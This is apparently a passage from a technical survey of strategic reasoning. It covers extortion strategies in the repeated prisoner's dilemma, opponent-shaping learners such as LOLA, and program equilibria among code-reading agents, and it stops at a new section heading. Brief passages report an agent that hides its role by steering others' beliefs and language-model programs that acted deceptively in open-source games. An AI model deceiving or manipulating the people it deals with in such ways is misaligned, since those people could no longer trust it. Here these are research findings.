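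In a simplified version with three strategies and the higher ε, the population settled at 60 per cent optimists with k = 1 and 40 per cent players with k = 0, who did well without predicting anyone. Optimism also needed a large enough prize. Optimism made almost no difference in a four-step game, but in an eight-step game it spread over a wider range of error rates than in the six-step one.

An earlier model showed a similar link between optimism and limited depth. In *Evolution of a theory of mind*, Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues (2024) gave each player a fixed belief about when others would take and a depth of reasoning. In the version that best matched human play in the six-step game, k = 2 was the most common depth and few players went beyond 3, as the researchers report in *ToM4AI 2026*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026). Players tended to overestimate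 how long others would wait, and used their reasoning to correct for it.

Players in both models never learn from experience and always assume that an opponent reasons exactly one step less than they do. A player who could learn how deeply others reason might do better. The results also depend on the pot growing. When Lenaerts and colleagues kept it the same size throughout, selection favoured neutral beliefs and little or no reasoning about the other player.

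## Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

When the same two people play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, a selfish player who plans ahead can do better than the short-sighted ones in Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' simulations. She can reward her partner just enough to make cooperation his best option and keep most of the gains for herself. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) presents policies that do this based only on the last round.

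### A policy that fixes the split

Such a policy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Suppose the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the extortioner wants to gain three times as much as her victim above the 1 point each gets when both defect. The table shows how she chooses the probabilities. It gives each one as a change from her last move, which counts as 1 if she cooperated and 0 if she defected.

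| Last round | Her gain over 1 | His gain over 1 | Her gain minus 3 times his | Change | Probability that she cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | −4/26 | 11/13 |
| She cooperated, he defected | −1 | 4 | −13 | −13/26 | 1/2 |
| She defected, he cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | +7/26 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Over a long game, the changes must average zero. The share of rounds in which she cooperates is the same whether one starts counting at round 1 or round 2, so her chance of cooperating next cannot on average differ from her rate of cooperating now. Each change equals her gain minus three times his, divided by 26. If the changes average zero, that difference does too, and

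her average score − 1 = 3 × (his average score − 1).

This argument assumes nothing about the victim's policy. He can change both scores, but he cannot break the link between them.

Press and Dyson reach the result with matrix algebra. Two policies that look back one round define a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present one. Press and Dyson write any weighted sum of the two long-run scores, plus a constant, as a ratio of two determinants. In the numerator, one column depends only on the extortioner's probabilities and another only on the payoffs and weights. If she chooses probabilities that make these columns equal, the numerator is zero, and so is the weighted sum plus the constant. They therefore call such policies "zero-determinant" strategies.

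The same recipe works for any extortion factor χ of at least 1. After each outcome, the change is

φ × [(her payoff − P) − χ × (his payoff − P)],

where φ is small enough to keep all four probabilities between 0 and 1. For a factor of 3, φ can be at most 1/13, and the table uses half of that. With χ = 1 and φ = 1/5, the recipe gives tit-for-tat, which links the two scores fairly.

### Why adapting leads to surrender

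The victim's best reply is to cooperate every time. The extortioner then cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds, so she averages 41/11, or about 3.73 points, and he averages 21/11, or about 1.91. The next table shows what happens if he cooperates randomly and less often.

| His rate of cooperation | His average | Her average |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 1.28 | 1.83 |
| 50% | 1.52 | 2.56 |
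| 75% | 1.73 | 3.20 |
| 100% | 1.91 | 3.73 |

A player who tries small changes and keeps whatever raises his own score will move down this table. Even from constant mutual defection, cooperating once raises his expected score. He loses 1 point in that round, but she cooperates in the next round with probability 7/26, and her cooperation then lasts two rounds on average while he defects. Each of those rounds brings him 4 extra points, so he gains about 2.15 points on average for the 1 point he gives up.

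Press and Dyson simulated a victim of this kind against an extortion factor of 5. He adjusted his four probabilities in small steps that raised his score, and they tried ten ways of weighting the steps. He always ended up cooperating fully, scoring 1.59 points to the extortioner's 3.94. They did not prove that every such path leads to full cooperation, but they tried many others and none got stuck before reaching it.

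Even if he learned her four probabilities exactly, his best reply would still be full cooperation. A longer memory would not help him either. Press and Dyson prove that for any policy he bases on a longer history, some policy that looks back only one round earns her the same score. Her score is limited because she must keep cooperation worthwhile for him. At a factor of 10, she can get at most 4.13 points, while he gets 1.31. As the factor grows, her maximum approaches 4.33 and his gain from cooperating approaches zero.

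### Refusing the offer

A victim who thinks about the extortioner's reasons can also defect until the extortioner offers better terms, if the extortioner can change policy. This turns the repeated game into an *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes a division and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing.

Suppose 1,000 rounds remain and he considers refusing for the first 100. He loses 0.91 points in each round he refuses, or 91 in total. If she then switches to a fair policy and both cooperate, he gains 1.09 points in each of the other 900 rounds, or 982 in total. Refusing is worthwhile if he thinks she is more than about 9 per cent likely to give in.

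The extortioner's decision depends on how long she expects her victim to refuse. If she waits, she gets 1 point a round while he refuses and 3.73 once he gives up, whereas a fair policy would earn her 3 points a round from the start. She should offer fair terms at once if she expects him to refuse for more than about 267 of the 1,000 rounds. A victim who intends to stop after 100 rounds therefore needs her to believe he would refuse for much longer.

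Refusal therefore works only if he believes that she is watching, can change her policy, and will recognise his defections as a refusal. She must also believe that he understands the offer and won't gradually start cooperating if she waits. If she thinks he merely adapts, Press and Dyson advise her to leave the policy running unattended. If he knows she has done so, he should give in, because she won't respond to his defections.

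He cannot tell from the extortioner's past moves whether she is still watching him or has left her strategy running unattended, because she follows the same four probabilities in both cases until he refuses. He needs to know what she believes about him and what she would do if she changed her mind. She would like him to think that she cannot change it. This kind of commitment also matters in the game of Chicken.

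A zero-determinant policy can also fix the other player's average score anywhere between 1 and 3, which gives two players who both understand these policies a fairer option. For example, a player who cooperates with probabilities 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, in the order of the first table, holds the other's average at 2 whatever the other does. In the online discussion *On “Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent”* (Press and Dyson, 2012), Press suggests a treaty in which each player sets the other's score to 3. Neither could then gain by secretly defecting, and each could lower the other's score as a penalty.

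### People facing an extortioner

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, tested how people respond to extortion. Sixty students at two German universities each played 60 rounds against one of four computer programs. The experimenters did not tell them how long the game would last or what kind of opponent they had. A lone defector earned €0.50, two cooperators €0.30 each, two defectors €0.10 each, and a lone cooperator nothing.

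Two of the programs were extortioners. The other two used "generous" policies, which also link the two players' scores but measure them from the €0.30 for mutual cooperation. When the players' combined score is lower than full cooperation would give, the generous program bears most of the loss.

| Program | Link it enforces | Students | Program's average per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | Gains 3 times as much as the human above €0.10 | 16 | €0.192 |
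| Mild extortion | Gains 1.5 times as much above €0.10 | 14 | €0.208 |
| Mild generosity | Loses 1.5 times as much below €0.30 | 14 | €0.235 |
| Strong generosity | Loses 3 times as much below €0.30 | 16 | €0.237 |

In all four cases, a student would have earned most by always cooperating. If students had done so, the strong extortioner would have made about €0.37 a round, but it made only about half that. The extortioners consistently earned more than the students they played, but the generous programs earned over 18 per cent more than the extortioners.

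The students cooperated in 67.7 per cent of rounds with a generous program and in 34.2 per cent with an extortioner. With the generous program, cooperation rose from 53 per cent in the first ten rounds to 76 per cent in the last ten. With the extortioner, it rose only from 30 to 40 per cent, an increase that could be due to chance, and a third of students never cooperated in the last ten rounds. Cooperating 10 per cent less with the strong extortioner cost a student €0.011 a round and the program €0.029.

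Hilbe and colleagues doubt that the students had too little time to learn, because the generous programs were just as complicated and offered similar incentives. More than half of the students said that equality had affected their decisions. But they could have resisted extortion without working out what the extortioner expected of them, because reciprocity is enough to defeat it. They cooperated 81 per cent of the time after the program had cooperated and 22 per cent after it had defected. A victim who plays strict tit-for-tat always ends up with about the same score as the extortioner, and with an extortion factor of 3 the scores can be equal only if both are 1.

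The programs could not change their policies, so the students could not win better terms by refusing. Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested whether people would give in if they knew they were facing a program (*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, 2016). They had 256 students play against the same strong extortion and strong generosity policies, and varied the length of the game and whether students knew their opponent was a computer.

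When students knew their opponent was a computer and played 500 rounds, the extortionate policy earned an average of 2.94 points a round and the generous policy 2.26. Students' cooperation with the extortionate policy rose from 56 per cent in the first hundred rounds to 76 per cent in the last hundred. In 60-round games, the two policies earned about the same when students knew they were playing a computer. When students did not know, the generous policy earned more at both lengths.

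The result fits the idea that refusal makes sense only against someone who might relent. But Wang and colleagues suggest people may also care less about fairness when dealing with a machine, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. The students knew their opponent was a computer but did not know that its policy was fixed. In Devaine and colleagues' hiding game, people lost points when they did not think their opponent had a mind. Here the same belief probably helped the students, because the programs could not respond to a refusal.

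### When extortion is the wrong reply

An extortioner has to guess how her opponent will react. A player who already knows the opponent's policy can often score higher with a different strategy. Against an unconditional cooperator, for example, extortion by a factor of 3 earns 3.73 points a round, while always defecting earns 5.

Glynatsi and Knight (2020), in *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies*, searched for such replies using 1,000 random pairs of opponents whose policies depend only on the previous round. For each pair, they looked for the single policy of this kind with the highest average score against the two opponents. They then measured its squared distance from the nearest extortionate zero-determinant policy.

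On this scale, an exact extortioner scores 0. With the same payoffs, always defecting scores about 0.06 and always cooperating about 1.24. The best replies had a median score of 0.17 and a mean of 0.34, with a long tail reaching 2.47. Some were close to extortion, but many were not. A low score does not prove that a policy is extortionate, since always defecting also scores low.

Glynatsi and Knight say that these best replies have a "theory of mind", by which they mean knowing how opponents behave and adjusting to it. That requires no second-order beliefs, because the opponents follow fixed policies and form no beliefs about the player. Glynatsi and Knight also tested a longer-memory policy that used the opponent's first two moves as well as both players' latest ones. Against 152 pairs of opponents, it always did at least as well as the best policy that remembered only one round, and often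 did better. Longer memory gives no advantage against a single opponent who looks back one round, but it can presumably help a player tell two opponents apart.

### Learning that anticipates learning

An extortioner profits because her policy determines what her victim learns. Programs can learn this if their learning rule accounts for the other player's learning. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) proposed such a rule, LOLA, in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*.

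Let θ₁ be a number that sets the agent's policy and θ₂ one that sets its partner's, and let V₁ and V₂ be their expected total payoffs. A *naive learner* treats the partner's policy as fixed and moves θ₁ in whatever direction raises V₁:

change in θ₁ = δ × ∂V₁/∂θ₁,

where δ is the size of the step. A LOLA agent assumes that its partner is about to take a naive step of its own, Δθ₂ = η × ∂V₂/∂θ₂, and tries to raise the payoff it will get *after* that step. To a close approximation, that payoff is

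V₁ + Δθ₂ × ∂V₁/∂θ₂.

Since Δθ₂ itself depends on θ₁, the agent can change what its partner learns. The LOLA rule is therefore

change in θ₁ = δ × [∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η × (∂V₁/∂θ₂) × (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)].

The added term is the value to the agent of a change in the partner's policy, multiplied by how much the agent can influence that change. Because real policies have many parameters, the derivatives are vectors and matrices.

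A small example shows the effect. Suppose cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the other 3. The agent copies its partner's last move with probability x and otherwise defects, while the partner cooperates with probability y. Their average payoffs are

V₁ = 3y − xy and V₂ = 3xy − y.

At x = 0.2 and y = 0.5, copying lowers the agent's score (∂V₁/∂x = −0.5), so a naive learner copies less. Its partner also learns to cooperate less, because ∂V₂/∂y = 3x − 1 = −0.4. LOLA adds η × 2.8 × 3, or 8.4η, to the agent's gradient of −0.5, so the agent copies more if η is above about 0.06. Once x passes one third, the partner gains by cooperating. The agent would score highest by keeping x barely above that point, which is again extortion, because a fully cooperative partner earns almost nothing there while the agent earns nearly 2.67.

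Foerster and colleagues tested the rule in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, using policies that depended only on the previous round. Their payoffs, with 3 added to each, were 3, 2, 1 and 0. In 50 training runs, pairs of LOLA agents learned policies consistent with tit-for-tat 81 per cent of the time, compared with 20.8 per cent for pairs of naive learners. The researchers also paired different kinds of learner, including a "second-order" version of LOLA built on the assumption that its partner uses LOLA. The table gives each learner's average score, also with 3 added.

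| Learner | Against a naive learner | Against LOLA | Against second-order LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.01 | 1.46 | 1.54 |
| LOLA | 1.72 | 1.96 | 1.86 |
| Second-order LOLA | 1.54 | 1.83 | not tested |

A naive learner does better with a LOLA partner than with another naive learner, but the LOLA agent takes the larger share of the gain. Second-order LOLA, which models its partner as a LOLA agent, earned no more than ordinary LOLA. Its model overestimates a naive learner's foresight, but it also did worse than ordinary LOLA against a LOLA agent, which it models correctly.

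When two LOLA agents play each other, each wrongly models the other as a naive learner. *COLA* (2022) describes them as "arrogant", because each expects to shape its partner without adapting to being shaped. LOLA agents also need a lot of information about each other. In a game where agents collect coins and harm each other by taking coins of the wrong colour, LOLA agents that could read each other's parameters took coins of their own colour about 80 per cent of the time. When they had to estimate the parameters from behaviour, they did so about 60 per cent of the time.

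LOLA predicts how the partner's policy will change without modeling the partner's beliefs. Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping*, apply the same mathematics to second-order beliefs. Their agent plays hidden-role games. It estimates the probability each observer assigns to each role it might have, predicts how its actions will change those probabilities by Bayes' rule, and chooses actions that lead to beliefs that benefit it. It can hide its role from enemies and reveal it to allies because it has no fixed aim to deceive. Sane and colleagues prove that if observers respond to the agent only through their beliefs about its role, shaping those beliefs is equivalent to shaping their policies.

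### How mutual extortion can produce cooperation

If two extortioners with fixed policies each insist on three times the other's gain, neither can gain anything, and both get only 1 point. In *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013) found that this makes extortion unstable in large populations. But when they removed extortioners from their simulations, average payoffs fell at every population size. Extortioners can spread among defectors, and because extortioners reward cooperation, more cooperative players can then take over.

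Learning agents can follow a similar path if each can both extort and be extorted. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) reports that learning-aware agents, which are trained to account for others' learning, extort naive learners but move towards cooperation when they meet each other. A group of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection. Cooperation emerged only when the group also included naive learners, which gave the learning-aware agents a reason to try extortion.

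Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, got the same effect without separate naive learners. Their agents are small neural networks that read the whole history of a 100-round game. Training changes an agent's weights between games. Within a game, the agent can also adapt by using the history to work out what kind of partner it has.

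Each agent played half its training games against another learning agent and half against fixed policies. A fixed policy consisted of five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents were not told which kind of partner they had. In each round, both players scored 1 point if they both cooperated and 0 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 2 and the cooperator scored −1.

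The learning agents came to cooperate with each other under both training methods that Weis and colleagues tried. They defected when the researchers removed the fixed policies, and also when the researchers told them at the start of each game which fixed policy they faced or that their partner was another learner. An agent that already knows what kind of partner it faces has no need to adapt during the game, so its partner cannot shape its behavior.

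The researchers then trained agents in stages to see how cooperation came about:

1. They trained an agent only against fixed policies. It learned to identify its partner within a game and switch to the best reply.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, by acting so that the frozen agent's best reply seemed to be cooperation. With one training method the new agent earned about 0.9 points a round, and with the other about 1.25, more than mutual cooperation would have paid.
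3. They trained two of these extortioners against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more during a game, and further training strengthened the change.

Unlike Press and Dyson's fixed extortioners, these agents could still be pressured. The third stage was reliable with Predictive Policy Improvement, the researchers' own method. An agent using it learns to predict the whole game and simulates 15 rounds ahead before choosing. Pairs using a standard method without such a model first moved towards cooperation, but some later collapsed into mutual defection. Forecasting a partner's reactions may explain the difference, although the methods differ in other ways too.

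Shaping does not always require much information about the partner. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to serve as a learning rule. After each match, it adjusts the agent's policy using the current policy, the agent's own payoffs and both sides' moves. It has no access to the partner's parameters, payoffs or learning rule. In training, matches against copies of itself and against naive learners each received 40 per cent of the weight, and matches against near-constant cooperators and defectors received the rest. The network was trained only to maximise the agent's lifetime payoff, except that copies playing each other were each credited with their average payoff. In tournaments covering five games, the rule had the best average score, ahead of methods that could observe their opponents' policies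 or parameters.

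## Programs that read each other's code

The learning rule that Lee and colleagues trained never saw its partner's policy, and a similarity score is only one number about that policy. But programs, unlike people, can read each other's whole policy before acting. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine two charitable funds run by open-source AI systems, each with $10,000 left to give. Each fund values a dollar spent by either fund on climate change at 2 units and a dollar spent on cleaning its own town's streets at 3. If both fight climate change, each gets 40,000 units, and if both clean streets, each gets 30,000. If only one cleans streets, it gets 50,000 and the other gets 20,000, so the funds face a prisoner's dilemma.

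In a *program game*, each of two players submits a program that receives the other program's source code and then chooses a move. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs where neither player could do better by submitting a different program. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004, although others had described the idea in the 1980s.

### Cooperating only with copies

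The simplest cooperative program, CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's source code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 3 points. If one player submits anything else, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 1, so the pair is an equilibrium even though the game is played only once. As with the similarity signal, a causal decision theorist can accept this reasoning.

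CliqueBot does not predict anything or model beliefs, but programs that compare code can enforce much more than mutual cooperation. Tennenholtz's main theorem is that programs can sustain any average payoffs the players could produce by choosing independently, provided that each player gets at least what she could secure if the others tried to minimize her payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, that minimum is 1 point. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) restates the theorem.

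Some of these equilibria are very unequal. Suppose one program cooperates 60 per cent of the time and the other always does, and each defects if the other's code differs from the expected code. The first player averages 3.8 points and the second 1.8, but if the second player submits anything else, she gets at most 1. The first player could cooperate only a third of the time and average 4.33 points to the second player's 1, which is the same limit that Press and Dyson's extortioner approaches.

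These equilibria are also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy of such a program makes the other defect. If two people had the same idea but wrote the test in a different order, their programs would also defect on each other. Looser tests are easier to fool. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, an interview by Filan (2026), Oesterheld recalls a tournament in about 2014 where many programs checked their opponent's code for particular words. He thinks the winner contained those words and defected anyway.

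### Proving that the other program will cooperate

A more robust program examines what the other program does, however it is written. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies one called FairBot, based on unpublished work by Vladimir Slepnev. FairBot searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, then cooperates if one exists and defects otherwise. The proof must use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers that can also express statements about programs. As long as these axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

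Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on a proof about the other's. This seems to create an endless regress, and mutual defection looks just as consistent as mutual cooperation. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 rules out mutual defection: if a system of axioms can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P. The theorem is less obvious than it sounds, because such a system cannot in general prove that whatever it proves is true.

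The argument for two FairBots goes as follows:

1. Let P be the statement "both FairBots cooperate".
2. Suppose P has a proof. Each FairBot will then find a proof that the other cooperates, so both will cooperate and P will be true.
3. Step 2 relies only on the programs' source code, so the axioms are strong enough to carry it out. They therefore prove "if P is provable, then P is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, they also prove P.
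5. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, and cooperates.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let S be the sentence "If S is provable, then P is true." If S had a proof, the system could combine S with the fact that S is provable to derive P. P would then be provable and, by the theorem's assumption, true. This reasoning shows that if S is provable, P is true, which is what S states. The system has therefore proved S, and P follows.

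The FairBots cooperate because each searches for a proof that the other will cooperate. Oesterheld explains to Filan that, by the same argument, two programs would both defect if each defected whenever it could prove that the other would defect, and otherwise cooperated.

FairBot's proof covers the whole loop of mutual prediction at once, instead of reasoning through it level by level. The proof also works between FairBots written in different programming languages, and between some that use different axioms.

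No program can always determine whether a proof exists, so a usable FairBot has to stop searching at some point. Andrew Critch proved that FairBots that check only proofs up to a fixed length still cooperate if the limit is high enough, even when their limits differ. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) describes a program that looks for a proof that *if* it cooperates, the other will too. This is trivial to prove about a copy, since both halves of the statement are then identical. Proving anything about a large neural network is much harder, and Cooper and colleagues consider this the main practical weakness of proof-based programs.

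### Catching unconditional cooperators

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and gets 3 points when it could have gotten 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the other program cooperates with it and defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. FairBot resembles Gauthier's cooperator, and PrudentBot resembles Danielson's.

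PrudentBot's second test needs an extra axiom stating that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic cannot prove itself. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. But if Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including that DefectBot cooperates, and FairBot would cooperate.

The table shows how many points the program in each row gets against the program in each column.

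| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **DefectBot** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **CliqueBot** | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **PrudentBot** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

CooperateBots and FairBots all cooperate when they play each other, so someone who watched only those games could not tell them apart. PrudentBot distinguishes them by using their code to work out how each would treat a defector. In a mixture of FairBots and CooperateBots, PrudentBot is the informed agent and the payoffs are the same as in the opening example, so reading the code is again worth up to 1 point.

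Barasz and colleagues prove that a program of this kind needs a test involving a third program. If its choice depends only on how its opponent acts toward it, and it provably cooperates with FairBot, it must also cooperate with CooperateBot. Both opponents provably cooperate with it, so it cannot tell them apart.

Barasz and colleagues defend exploiting CooperateBot by comparing it to a cold virus. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, but it almost certainly won't, so in a sense it cooperates unconditionally. People still don't feel obliged to cooperate in return by infecting their friends.

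Oesterheld is less sure that an agent should defect when a strategic player wrote the program. She might submit CooperateBot on some occasions and a tester on others, where the tester runs the agent's program against CooperateBot and copies what it does. An agent that cooperates with both gets 3 points each time. If it defects on CooperateBot, it gains 2 points whenever it meets one, but the tester now defects too, which costs the agent 2 points whenever it meets a tester. Defecting therefore pays only if CooperateBots are more common than testers. (An agent could cooperate with CooperateBot and defect on the tester, so the player would need a second tester to check for that, and so on.)

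No program does best against every opponent, because for any program X, someone can write an opponent that cooperates with everyone except X. Barasz and colleagues describe TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. CooperateBot gets 3 points against TrollBot, and PrudentBot gets 1. Barasz and colleagues do not expect to meet a TrollBot in practice, but they have not found a satisfactory definition of "best" that excludes such cases.

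### Simulating the other program

A program could also run its opponent's code and copy the result. Two such programs would never finish, because each would run the other, which would run the first again. Oesterheld (2018) solves this in *Robust program equilibrium* with the ε-grounded FairBot, which cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies its move.

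If ε is 1 per cent, two of these programs run an average of 99 nested simulations before one of them cooperates outright. The program that was simulating it copies this move, as does the one above that, until both cooperate. Oesterheld compares the method to tit-for-tat, with the outright cooperation as its first move. The smaller ε is, the longer the programs take, but a large ε invites exploitation. Suppose a player submits a program that cooperates with probability c, independently each time it runs. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, she averages

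1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)c − (1 − ε)c².

When ε is 1 per cent, DefectBot (c = 0) gets 1.04 points, while a program that always cooperates (c = 1) gets 3. Always cooperating is the best reply when ε is at most one third. Above that, defecting occasionally scores higher.

The ε-grounded FairBot is easy to write and can face an opponent whose code nobody can interpret, as long as that code runs. It can also cooperate with programs that work quite differently. In his 2022 note, Oesterheld proves that it and FairBot cooperate with each other. The original PrudentBot, however, defects against it, because it cooperates with DefectBot 1 per cent of the time and so fails PrudentBot's second test. PrudentBot then averages 1.04 points and its opponent 0.99, although both could have had 3 by cooperating. To fix this, Oesterheld relaxes the second test to accept any program that defects against DefectBot with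 probability at least θ, where θ is no more than 1 − ε.

With three players, each program has two others to simulate. Each run starts nearly two more on average, so the simulations multiply without end. Simulating just one opponent, picked at random, does not always help. If that opponent defects, the program may be unable to determine whether the opponent defected first or was punishing the third player, and therefore which of them to punish.

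Cooper and colleagues get around this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program uses the sequence to determine which round of an imaginary repeated game it is in, then simulates everyone in the earlier rounds by passing them a later part of the sequence. The simulated programs cannot detect that they are being simulated. With a shared sequence, programs of this kind can sustain any payoffs that leave every player strictly better off than her guaranteed minimum. Cooper and colleagues prove that without a shared sequence, simulation cannot achieve everything that comparing source code can.

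### Paying to simulate

So far, both programs could read each other without losing any payoff. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) instead studies games in which one player can give up some payoff to simulate the other. A follow-up, *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues, 2025), includes a trust game in which Bob's robot asks Alice to lend it $100,000. The robot can either invest the money at a profit and share the proceeds with her, or steal it. The payoffs are in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

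| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts it** | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, Bob would make the robot defect, so Alice walks out and both get nothing. Suppose she can pay 2 to find out what the robot will do. If she always did so, Bob would make the robot cooperate. But then she could save the 2 by trusting the robot without checking, which would tempt Bob to make it defect.

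Alice and Bob can settle into an equilibrium where both choose at random. Let d be the chance that the robot defects. Alice earns 20 − 120d on average if she trusts it blindly. If she simulates it, she trusts it only when it will cooperate, and earns 20(1 − d) − 2 on average. Her two averages are equal when d is 2 per cent. Bob gets 20 if the robot cooperates, whether or not Alice simulates it. If it defects, he gets 100 when she trusts it blindly and nothing when she simulates it. His average is therefore the same whether the robot cooperates or defects when she trusts it blindly one time in five. In this equilibrium, Alice averages 17.6 and Bob 20, and both do much better than without simulation.

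Alice simulates four times in five at any price up to about 16.7, because that rate keeps Bob indifferent. Lowering the price within that range makes the robot more honest, since d is always the price divided by 100, but doesn't make Alice simulate more often. The old outcome also remains an equilibrium. If Alice is sure enough that the robot will defect, she walks out without paying to simulate it.

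Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove a general version of this result for games in which both players would do better than in any equilibrium of the original game if the simulated player could commit to a move in advance. Such a game has an equilibrium with simulation that both players prefer to every equilibrium without it, provided that simulating lowers the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount and that the simulated player does equally well however the simulator chooses among its best replies.

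Outside such games, simulation may help only one player or even hurt both. In a zero-sum game, the simulated player can never benefit. The theorem also makes the strong assumptions that the robot cannot tell a simulation from the real game and that its owner does not supply fake code or change the code after sharing it.

### When the other player randomises

Alice has also had to learn the robot's actual move. If the robot uses randomness she cannot predict, she can learn only the odds of each move by simulating it. The difference can be large. Nostradamus beat the random player at rock-paper-scissors only because it could predict the actual moves.

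Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues show that simulation has no benefit in the trust game if it reveals only the probability p that the robot will cooperate. Once Alice knows p, she will trust the robot as long as 20p − 100(1 − p) is not negative, which means p must be at least 5/6, or about 83 per cent. Bob has no reason to set p any higher. Alice would need p to be at least 85 per cent to recover the 2 she paid to simulate, but that money is already gone when she decides whether to trust the robot. She can foresee this, so she does not simulate. Bob then does best to have the robot always defect, so Alice walks out.

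The same thing happens in any game where the simulated player sees the simulator's move before choosing its own, provided it never picks a reply when another would be better for both. It can plan to respond so harshly to every move but one that the simulator chooses that move and accepts no more than she could have guaranteed herself. She then gains nothing by simulating.

Simulation becomes useful again if Alice can trust the robot partially. Suppose she can limit what it can steal, and it cannot tell whether she has. Under partial trust, Alice and Bob each gain 10 if the robot cooperates, and if it defects, Alice loses 25 and Bob gains 25. If p falls below about 88 per cent, Alice does better to switch from full to partial trust, which would cost Bob money. He therefore keeps p at that level most of the time, which gives Alice an expected profit of about 5.9 from full trust, more than the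 price of simulating.

In the resulting equilibrium, Bob submits an always-defecting robot 8 per cent of the time. Alice simulates the robot about 31 per cent of the time and otherwise trusts partially without checking. She averages about 3.4 and Bob about 17.2. Alice earns far less than when she could learn the robot's exact move, but both still do better than if she walked out.

Learning only the odds can also help when players have to coordinate on one of several ventures as well as trust each other. Sometimes it is better than learning the exact move. For example, a partner who protects her share of the profits with a random password is safe from someone who knows only how she generates passwords, but she might refuse to work with someone who could predict the password itself. Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues prove that determining whether this kind of simulation will help is NP-hard,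 so an efficient method that works for every game is unlikely to exist.

### Language models that write their policies as code

Most modern AI systems that learn to play games store their policies as neural network weights, which other agents cannot usefully read. Language models can avoid this problem because they can read and write ordinary code. In the rock-paper-scissors experiments by Hennes and colleagues, the programs that Gemini revised after seeing opponents' code were much harder to exploit than those it wrote without information about opponents.

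Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, turn this into a training method. A language model reads the other agent's program and writes one that should do well against it. The model then revises its program using the program's score in the game and the results of tests that check whether the code runs properly. The agents take turns, each replying to the other's latest program. The researchers report that the method solved several standard coordination games and Level-Based Foraging, a game where agents move around a grid and must cooperate to collect some of the food.

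These tasks reward agents for working together, so they do not test whether a program can resist exploitation. The method might also have trouble producing cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, because the best reply to a program that ignores its opponent's code is to defect. Cooperation would probably not start unless one of the agents first wrote a program like FairBot.

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tests language models in games that include such dilemmas. It measures how well the models predict and classify the strategies in other programs, and has them write their own programs over repeated games, both in pairs and in evolving populations. Some of the strategies that emerged were cooperative, some maximised their own payoff, and some were deceptive even though the other player could read the code.

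## A seller and a blackmailer who predict how you decide

In most of those games, reading the other side's code helped both players reach a deal. But someone who knows how an agent decides can also design an offer to exploit it. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a sale that takes money from causal decision theorists. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) discusses a blackmail letter that does the same to evidential decision theorists. In both cases, the victim knows exactly what the adversary is doing.

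### Two boxes for sale

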